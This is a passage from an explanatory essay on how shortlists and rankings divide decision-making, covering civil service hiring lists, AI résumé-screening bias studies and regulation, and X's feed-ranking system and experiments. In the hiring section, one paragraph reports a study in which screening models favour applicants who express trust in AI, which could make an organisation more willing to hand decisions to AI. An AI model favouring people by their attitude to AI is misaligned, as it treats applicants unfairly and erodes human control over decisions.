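- at a score that experts, using an analysis of the job, think shows an applicant is highly qualified;
- at a score based on business necessity, for example to limit the number of people who go on to an expensive interview;
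- after a fixed number of the highest-ranked applicants;
- after a fixed percentage of them.

The number of applicants affects the hiring manager's discretion under some of these methods but not others. If the agency sends forward the top ten, she has 3.32 bits of discretion whether 200 or 2,000 people apply, ignoring ties for the last place. If it sends the top 10%, she has 4.32 bits (20 names) with 200 applicants and 7.64 bits (200 names) with 2,000. A cut-off score might let through sixty people one year and four the next, so nobody knows beforehand how much choice she will have.

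OPM's main reason for the change was that the rule of three restricted managers too much. They often appointed nobody, which wasted everyone's time. Leaving the post empty was in effect a fourth option, and its frequent use suggests that many lists of three contained no one the manager wanted. OPM also argues that scores allow finer distinctions than category rating, since a candidate with 97 counts as better qualified than one with 96. This argument is weaker, because the manager can generally choose the candidate with 96 anyway. The ranking matters mostly for deciding who makes the cut-off and for applying the rules that favour military veterans.

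Those rules can leave a manager fewer choices than the list has names. She must follow a special procedure to pass over a veteran entitled to preference and choose a lower-ranked non-veteran. In OPM's own example, the manager receives 30 names for ten jobs, and 17 belong to veterans, including the top six. The first job must therefore go to one of the 17, which gives her 4.09 bits of discretion instead of 4.91. She must also choose "with sole regard to merit and fitness", a standard that Grant's commission thought it could not impose.

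The manager can herself remove a candidate from the list once she has considered that person for three appointments and chosen others. She needs a documented reason and the personnel director's approval. OPM first proposed that she could remove only one candidate per appointment, and only after an interview. It dropped both conditions after commenters objected, but capped removals at the number of jobs still to fill. Without a cap, managers could have used removals to get around veterans' preference.

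OPM received 15 sets of comments. One organisation thought OPM's example of a list, the top ten people or the top 10%, was too restrictive, and OPM replied that agencies could send more. A federal agency called veterans' preference unfair, but OPM has to apply it because Congress made it law.

Another organisation warned that people could rig the process. A manager whose friend ranks ninth could set the limit at ten, and a scorer who knows the limit could move a favourite just inside it. The organisation wanted to hide the applicants' identities from whoever sets the limit, and the limit from whoever does the scoring. OPM declined, pointing out that agencies must choose their method before they advertise the job and that it audits their hiring. Choosing early stops a manager from fitting the limit to the applicants, but the agency must also state its method in the advertisement, so the scorers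 can know what a favourite must do to get through.

A longer list also brings back the danger that worried Grant's commission. If sixty people pass the cut-off, a manager under political pressure is far more likely to find the favoured candidate among them than among the top three.

### Lists that bind a president

Congress has often told the president to choose an official from a list drawn up by its own leaders. *Common Legislative Encroachments On Executive Branch Authority* (1989), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, called this unconstitutional because Congress has no part in choosing a nominee beyond the Senate's consent. It made the same objection to binding lists from state governors or others outside the constitutional process, if the official would exercise significant authority. A footnote added that anyone who draws up such a list also exercises significant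 authority and would therefore need a constitutional appointment. This treats writing the list as part of the appointment, which fits the 79% figure better than Akerman's view does.

Akerman cited an opposing view from an earlier attorney general, Hugh Legaré, who thought Congress could make the Treasury secretary choose customs inspectors from several people nominated by a collector of customs. The two opinions may be compatible, since a collector was the secretary's subordinate, while the leaders of Congress are not subordinate to the president.

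The Department of Justice replaced the 1989 memorandum in 1996. It still objected to laws by which Congress in effect makes an appointment, but it now accepted that state officials and private citizens could exercise significant federal authority without a constitutional appointment. That change undermines the footnote's argument about lists from governors, but not the objection to lists from congressional leaders. The department also concluded that Congress may have ordinary federal employees selected however it likes, so even a list of one would now be constitutional for many civil service jobs.

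State courts have mostly accepted binding lists, under constitutions that often give legislatures more control over appointments. In *Lanza v Wagner*, Fuld (1962), writing for New York's highest court, upheld a law that made the mayor of New York City choose nine members of the Board of Education from a private panel's nominees. The panel consisted of three university heads and the presidents of eight civic, business, labour and other organisations. Fuld cited decisions from many other states that had accepted such lists, though courts in Illinois and Missouri had rejected them.

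The panel had to nominate at least 18 people, enough for 48,620 possible boards, or 15.6 bits of discretion. It nominated 26, which raised the mayor's discretion to 21.6 bits. The law discouraged short lists. If the panel had sent only ten names, the mayor would have had to take five members from the list and could have filled the other four seats freely.

But the law did not prevent packing. A panel could have named nine allies and nine people whom no mayor would appoint, and if the mayor had refused to choose, the state education commissioner would have chosen from the same names. Eleven people from rival institutions might have struggled to agree on such a scheme. In an earlier case that Fuld quotes, about a similar list for Boston's zoning board, the Massachusetts court simply presumed that the nominating societies would name the best people they could find.

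## Software that shortlists job applicants

Private employers have no rule of three, and many use software to do the work that civil service examiners did. An employer advertises a job and states its criteria, such as a nursing licence and two years' experience. The software filters out applications that fail the fixed requirements, then scores and ranks the rest. A recruiter reads from the top of the ranking and may never reach the bottom.

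Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software forwards 20 and the recruiter hires one. By the count used above for the rule of three, the software does 5.64 bits of the narrowing, or 57%, and the recruiter does 4.32. The split is more uneven for the applicants, because the software rejects 980 of them and the recruiter rejects 19.

### Rejection before anyone looks

An applicant who reaches the recruiter can explain a gap in her career, but if the software rejects her because it misread her licence, nobody will notice. The employer can learn from a bad hire, but it never finds out how well the other 980 applicants would have done, so the same mistake can go on for years.

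*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). But a low rank has the same effect as a rejection if the recruiter stops reading before reaching that applicant. Recruiters are more likely to read further down the list when the pool is small. According to earlier research, candidates in the bottom half of a small pool's ranking can be shortlisted 18–31% of the time.

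Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. It then recommends applicants whom the model scores above 0.5. The employer influences the selection rule mainly by choosing the employees. If those employees are unusually cautious, the model may favour cautious applicants, whether or not caution helps in the job.

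The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. The average position had 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to consider about 1,000 of the people who applied. A tool can exclude this many people while doing very little of the narrowing, since cutting a pool to 58.2% of its size takes only 0.78 bits.

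### Matched résumés with different names

Researchers test whether a model's ranking depends on something irrelevant by giving it two résumés that differ in one detail. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description. According to the summary of their results in *BiasLab* (2026), the models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with White men.

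Newer tests of chat models point the other way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level American jobs. The profiles in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

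GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found a preference for women in a Japanese setting, significant in four of five models.

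One likely reason for the conflict with the 2024 results is that Wilson and Caliskan tested a different kind of model. Their models turn text into numbers for comparison, and developers generally do less to train social bias out of such models than out of chatbots. Hiring software can use either kind, so an employer cannot infer from Gao and colleagues' results that its own product has stopped favouring White names.

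The average gap can also be small even when many decisions change. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of those favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Most of these differences cancel out, so the gap is only three points. The model's average preference for Black names does not help the 1,460 or so Black candidates who lost out to an identical White one. As a control, swapping one White name for another would show how much of this is plain instability.

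Removing names does not solve the problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared anonymised résumés that differed only in the languages listed, using 98 jobs with no stated language requirement. The version associated with Chinese applicants had the highest average win rate in all four models tested. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés with names lower than nameless copies, while others scored them higher. One model penalised Black, Hispanic and White names alike on an underqualified résumé. Comparing those groups only with each other would have missed this penalty, which would matter in a pool where only some applications carry names.

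According to *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models that screen résumés can also favour applicants who express trust in AI over equally qualified ones who don't. An organisation that hired this way could end up with staff more willing to delegate further decisions to AI.

### Recruiters who see a biased recommendation

Employers often answer such findings by pointing out that a person makes the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how much protection that gives. In their study, 528 people in the United States completed 1,526 usable screening tasks. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so the participant was in effect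 choosing which of the other four to leave out, which amounts to two bits of discretion.

The researchers varied the recommendations that participants saw, which they presented as coming from an AI. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
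| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

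Participants may have followed the recommendation because it was a convenient way to break a tie, rather than out of the deference that people showed in the simulated decisions to kill. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could only pick among them, in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense. The experiment does not show that people would accept a machine's recommendation over a clearly better candidate. But near-ties must be common among the top 20 of 1,000 applicants, and if a recruiter breaks them all by following the ranking, the software's share of the narrowing is much more than 57%.

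### Who else is on the shortlist

Whether a finalist is hired may also depend on who the other finalists are. Johnson, Hekman and Chan (2016), in *If There's Only One Woman in Your Candidate Pool*, argued that a lone woman has statistically no chance of being hired. In their first study, 144 undergraduates judged three candidates, according to Mental Floss' *The Token Woman or Minority in a Job Pool Has Zero Chance*. They later analysed three years of academic hiring at a university, covering 598 finalists and 174 job offers, with three to eleven finalists per job, according to GWEC's *Why more than one woman is needed in a candidate pool*. Mic's *Being the Only Woman or Person of Color Applying for a Job* reports that women were 79.14 times more likely to be hired if there was another woman in the pool, and that the corresponding figure for people of colour was 193.72.

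Those figures are ratios of odds, which exaggerate the difference in probability. If a pool with one woman had a 1% chance of leading to a woman being hired, multiplying the odds by 79.14 would give a pool with two women a 44% chance. In a pool of four, a random draw would give slightly more, 50%. The ratio is so large because lone women were almost never hired, and a few more hires would change it a great deal. If their true chance were 5%, the same 44% would give a ratio of only 15. The university data also cannot be used to separate the effect of the list from the attitudes of whoever wrote it, since a department that shortlists two women may be keener to hire one.

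No direct replication seems to exist. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* (Ceci and Williams, 2015) provides some evidence against a general penalty for being the only woman. In the study, 158 academics ranked two men and one slightly less accomplished woman, and another 94 ranked two women and one slightly less accomplished man. Both groups preferred the stronger candidates to the lone woman or man, which fits a preference for merit at least as well as a bias against whoever stands out.

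Some organisations require at least one finalist from an underrepresented group. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule, under which American football teams must interview minority candidates for head coach. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled such a requirement in 2018. In their model, two groups have the same distribution of true potential, but the committee choosing finalists underestimates everyone in one group by the same factor. The employer's payoff is the finalists' total true potential. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the requirement can raise this payoff as well as the group's representation, depending on the strength of the bias, the size of the group and the distribution of potential.

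Suppose a committee has two places to fill and is considering two men with potentials of 10 and 7 and a woman with a potential of 9, which it underestimates as 4.5. It chooses the men, for a total potential of 17. If it must include the woman, it chooses her and the stronger man, for a total of 19. If her true potential were only 6, the requirement would reduce the total from 17 to 16.

The size of the undervalued group matters because a larger group is likely to have a better top candidate. Suppose potential is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each group has ten candidates, and the committee is so biased that it would otherwise never choose from the undervalued group. The requirement then replaces the second-best candidate in the favored group, who averages 0.82, with the best in the undervalued group, who averages 0.91. If the undervalued group had only four candidates, its best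 would average 0.80 and the employer would lose slightly.

The model measures the quality of the finalists but does not include the final choice among them. If the interviewer shares the committee's bias, the requirement may change the list without changing who gets the job.

Another option is to lengthen the list. Lucas, Giurge and colleagues studied informal recruitment, in which a manager writes down people who come to mind. In two of their experiments, according to the British Psychological Society, they randomly assigned people to name either three or six candidates for film director or technology executive. Longer lists tend to include more women in such fields because the first names people think of fit their image of the job.

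Adding a candidate can also change how the existing ones look. Suppose one finalist has more experience and another has better test scores. Adding a third who is slightly worse than the first on both should make no difference, but people often become more likely to choose the first. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, studied this attraction effect in language models and notes that earlier research had found it in human recruiters. Someone compiling a shortlist could use the effect to favor one candidate, which would be less obvious than adding someone clearly unsuitable.

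### Calculating an impact ratio

American regulators compare groups by their selection rates. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are split into two groups of 500. Of the 20 the software forwards, 14 are from the first group and six are from the second. The selection rates are 2.8% and 1.2%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.43. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whatever the employer's intention.

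Bommasani and colleagues also require the difference to be statistically significant, with a test statistic of at least 1.96. Here it is 1.81. The first group does more than twice as well, but a single shortlist of 20 is too small to rule out chance.

The length of the shortlist affects both results. The next table assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve, with the second group's average about a third of a standard deviation lower. That gap produces the 14 and 6 in the example.

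| Forwarded | From the first group | From the second group | Impact ratio | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 124 | 76 | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 284 | 216 | 0.76 | 4.3 |
| 800 | 424 | 376 | 0.89 | 3.8 |

The same software passes the four-fifths rule if the recruiter asks for 800 names and fails it badly if she asks for 20. The ratio of selection rates is worst on the shortest list, but that is also the only list on which the difference between the rates is not statistically significant. An auditor would have to combine many shortlists to detect the problem.

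Combining results from different positions can hide adverse impact. For example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could recommend both sexes at the same rate overall. Across all pymetrics applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, as they think American guidelines require, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

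Even the overall figure of 0.90 depends on the share of applicants pymetrics recommended. If scores again followed bell curves and employers had forwarded only the top 2%, the same gap in scores would have produced a ratio of about 0.70.

A low ratio does not prove that a tool treats equally good applicants differently, because the groups may differ in ways relevant to the job. The matched résumés test directly for unequal treatment. The ratio's legal importance in the United States is also in doubt. Executive Order 14281 of 2025 questioned liability for unintentional adverse impact, and Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo from June 2026 argued that enforcing this liability contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

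### When a ranking counts as the decision

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the city's Local Law 144 the first of its kind in the country. The law covers tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

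This test can give different answers for applicants to the same job. A recruiter who interviews 20 of 1,000 applicants can truthfully say that the score was one of many factors in deciding whom to hire. But if the software forwarded those 20 on their scores alone, its output was the only factor in rejecting the other 980. An employer that considers only the final choice may wrongly conclude that the law does not apply.

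Covered employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary with the impact ratios and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other laws. The guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers for the audit, which could hide the differences between positions that Bommasani and colleagues found. They also say that employers have too much freedom to decide whether the law covers them.

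Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that the law has been in force since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised its enforcement. Enforcement may become stricter, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive action from the responsible city agency across its work.

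The EU's Court of Justice took a broader approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman, and a lender refused her a loan. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency could say that it decided nothing, while the lender would be unable to explain the score.

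By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores job applicants could be making the decision when an employer rejects someone because of a low score. The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by other legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. An applicant can then generally demand human intervention and contest the result. The judgment concerned credit, so courts still have to decide when an employer relies "strongly" on a ranking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the underlying article, which could affect how widely the judgment applies.

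In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting applicants. She distinguished such delegation from the use of software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. In effect, a vendor is more likely to count as an agent if its software has discretion.

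In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join together in an age discrimination claim, and in June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In two filings on 10 November, the company opposed wider class claims and asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

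Workday says that employers decide whom to reject and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most members of the group. It also points out that plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This resembles a fixed-list comparison, but a weak one, because the employers had different jobs and applicants. If 1,000 people apply for each job, 999 will be rejected or hear nothing with or without the software. It would be better to compare how many applicants reached an interview.

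The EU's AI Act classes AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems that do not materially influence decisions are exempt unless they profile people, so most ranking software should be covered. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

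### One tool used by many employers

The main defence of shortlisting software is that the people it replaces are also biased and inconsistent. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo but larger than the gaps for several newer models.

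Software is also much easier to test than recruiters are. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models to see what would have happened if each person had applied for every job. No one could ask 495 recruiters to do the same. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every job.

Critics reply that a biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants, while a shared tool can reject the same person at every employer that uses it. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one poor set of results could count against someone for most of a year. Forty-two of its models were each used by more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would also be rejected by it at the next.

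Bommasani and colleagues found that one in 25 people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all of them. If each position had independently turned away 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about one in 6,000. The observed rate was also higher than a baseline that accounted for how selective each position was, which matters because people who apply for many jobs may choose more selective ones. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

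In the data from Kline and his colleagues, by contrast, repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared vendor explains the difference, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a tool. Kline and his colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters deciding independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates.

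Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people from work. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of candidates will be left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. Even if all employers rank candidates identically, someone rejected by one may be hired by another, because the first employer hires its top choice and the runner-up then tops the next employer's list.

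Suppose ten employers, each with one job, shortlist half of the same 1,000 applicants. Together they reject 5,000 applications, however they rank people. If they share one ranking, all ten reject the same 500 people, but if their rankings are unrelated, only about one person is rejected by all ten. Either way, there are only ten jobs, so 990 people don't get one. Hedden and Raghavan concede that being shortlisted can provide encouragement and interview practice, but think it often does little for someone who doesn't get a job.

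Their argument is about how many people miss out and doesn't address which people should. If the shared tool undervalues a good nurse because she played its games badly, no employer using it will find out that she is good. If employers used different tools, one might rate her correctly. Hedden and Raghavan find this kind of objection more persuasive, since a variety of algorithms contains more information than any one of them. A single tool that combined them all could do at least as well, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

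## Social media feeds that rank posts from chosen accounts

A low rank in a social media feed can hide a post, just as a low rank in hiring software can hide an applicant. The platform ranks the posts, and the user reads from the top until she loses interest. X, known as Twitter until July 2023, is the easiest platform to study because it has published large parts of its ranking code.

### How X builds a feed

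In 2023 Twitter explained how it built its main feed, For You. Users were posting roughly 500 million tweets a day. Whenever someone opened the app, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets, scored each one, applied filters and mixed in advertisements. The process took under 1.5 seconds on average and ran about five billion times a day.

X has since rebuilt the system around a model derived from Grok, its chatbot. X (2026) describes the version it released in May as follows:

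1. One program collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches all of X for posts by strangers that match her past reactions.
2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts or containing words that she has muted.
3. The model predicts how likely she is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author.
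4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts raise a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it.
5. It reduces the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of strangers' posts.
6. It sorts the posts, takes the top ones and removes any that are deleted, spam or gory.

The weights determine which kinds of post rank highest. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The next table applies them to two invented posts, ignoring all other reactions.

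| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with the 2023 weights | Score if likes and replies both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1175 | 0.105 |
| A political insult | 2% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the insult ranks higher because one reply, angry or friendly, counts as much as 27 likes. With equal weights the photo would rank well above the insult, so whoever sets the weights can reverse the order without changing the list or the predictions.

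In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the weights the most important thing Twitter had revealed. They were not in the code, because Twitter changed them often and stored them separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the weights are also missing from the code X released in September 2025. That code lists 30 weights, all with a default of zero, and X keeps the actual values elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore see which reactions X predicts but not how much weight it gives each one.

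Authors could also pay to influence the ranking. The code from March 2023 multiplied the scores of posts by Twitter Blue subscribers by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its reach. The multipliers were gone by 2025, but the ranking model still received each author's subscription status. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how much the status affected the ranking.

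### When a user reads 30 of 600 posts

If the accounts a user follows publish 600 posts between visits and she reads 30, the ranking determines which 570 posts, or 95%, she never sees. Thirty was the average for one session in a study of Twitter cited in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Choosing 30 posts from 600 takes about 168 bits of information, and two rankers that each chose at random would have only 1.5 posts in common on average. She could still see all 600, since the platform has not removed any, but she would have to scroll through 20 times as many posts.

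Showing the newest posts first would hide 95% of them too. It leaves the software no discretion, but it gives authors a reason to post often, because someone who posts 40 times a day gets 40 times as many chances to be seen as someone who posts once. The user can avoid both problems by following fewer accounts. If those accounts published only 30 posts between her visits, she would read them all and the order would hardly matter.

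Order affects behaviour even when people can see every post. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten posts and asked them to pick one to three to read more about. Everyone saw the same posts, but the researchers rotated their order. Moving a post from the top to sixth through tenth place reduced the odds of a participant picking it by about 40%. For example, if 30% of people would pick a post at the top, about 20% would pick it in those lower positions.

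Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, and they did not rate lower posts as less relevant, trustworthy or well made. The order seems to have directed their attention without changing their opinion of the posts. The effect should be far larger in a real feed, where most users never reach the 300th post.

### Posts from accounts the user never chose

When a feed shows only posts from followed accounts, the user has set the list. X has offered such a feed, called Following, alongside For You. Users will still see some authors they did not choose in Following, because the accounts they follow can retweet other people's posts. In For You, the software also adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, so it supplies part of the list as well as choosing from it.

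A large part of the feed comes from accounts the user did not choose. Twitter said in 2023 that posts from followed accounts made up half of the For You feed on average, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* gives about the same share for the 1,500 candidate posts. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) collected 9.79 million posts from the feeds of test accounts around the 2024 American presential election. Accounts they did not follow wrote 55–63% of the posts shown to test accounts with a political leaning, and all of the posts shown to neutral ones. X's 2026 description gives no figure for this share.

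By default, the 2025 code multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, though X may use another value. If a stranger had posted the political insult in the table above, its score would fall from 0.28 to 0.21, and it would still rank above the friend's photo.

If strangers wrote half of the 30 posts a user reads, she sees only 15 of the 600 posts by accounts she chose and misses 97.5% of them. Choosing those 15 takes about 98 bits. The software picks the other 15 from a pool that Twitter put at hundreds of millions. With a pool of 200 million, that takes about 373 bits, so nearly four-fifths of the discretion is over posts from outside her list. This count overstates the software's discretion because many of those posts are in languages she can't read. Still, her choice of accounts puts no direct limit on half of what she sees.

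### Experiments that reorder the feed or change the list

Three groups of researchers have measured how different rankings affect X's users. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. *Science* published the work in 2025. Milli and colleagues compared the top of the engagement-based feed with the newest posts from followed accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*), paid people to use either the For You feed or the time-ordered one. The participant counts below include the control groups, and SD stands for standard deviation.

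| Change to the feed | List | People | Duration | Main effect | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | Same | 727 | 7 days | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer out of 100 | Likes, reposts, time on X |
| Hostile posts inserted | Changed | 529 | 7 days | Feelings 2.5 degrees colder | Likes, reposts, time on X |
| Top ten posts by engagement instead of the newest ten | Changed | 806 | Up to four surveys | Posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD | Left-leaning users' view of their own side |
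| Time order replaced by For You | Changed | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Political attitudes 0.12 SD more conservative | Polarisation, partisanship, wellbeing |
| For You replaced by time order | Changed | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None | Attitudes, polarisation, partisanship, wellbeing |

Only the experiment in the top row is a fixed-list comparison. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostile or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts further down the feed for half the participants.

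People could still reach the flagged posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did, so reordering the feed was almost as effective as deleting the posts. Across the study, 74% of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

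Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.1-degree change to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. However, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be nearly zero or almost twice as large. Also, X rather than the user had chosen the list they held fixed, and it included strangers. In their other experiment, they had to change the list by inserting hostile posts from other participants' feeds, because they had no access to X's full stock of posts.

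#### Engagement order against time order

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each participant's engagement-based feed and the ten newest tweets from the accounts they followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the participant about each tweet. The tweets Twitter ranked highest were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 SD. They also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

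These differences are fairly large, and each participant served as their own control. But Twitter's feed at the time also included posts from accounts they didn't follow, so the comparison does not show how much of the anger came from those posts and how much from reordering the rest. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

#### Turning the algorithm on and off

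Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the participants had been using the time-ordered feed and the rest had been using For You. The researchers randomly assigned people from each group to one of the two feeds. Among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, those assigned to For You were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, positively.

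Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. That group was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the difference. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had already changed the list of accounts people followed. Among people who started with the time-ordered feed, 11.7% of those who switched to For You followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they keep seeing those accounts' posts in the time-ordered feed.

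This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had actively chosen time order before the study may simply react differently to ranking. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off remained. But they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

The result may also explain the findings of an earlier experiment. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with time-ordered ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. The academics only turned the algorithm off, after years in which it could have influenced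 whom people followed, yet many people took the findings to mean that ranking has little political influence. The switch to time order also changed the list wherever the ranked feed had included posts from accounts a user didn't follow.

The *Nature* study's finding on polarisation matches the Meta study's but seems to conflict with that of Piccardi and colleagues. The size of the change in people's feeds could explain the difference. For You raised the share of conservative posts by only 2.9 percentage points compared with time order, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one especially hostile kind of post from view.

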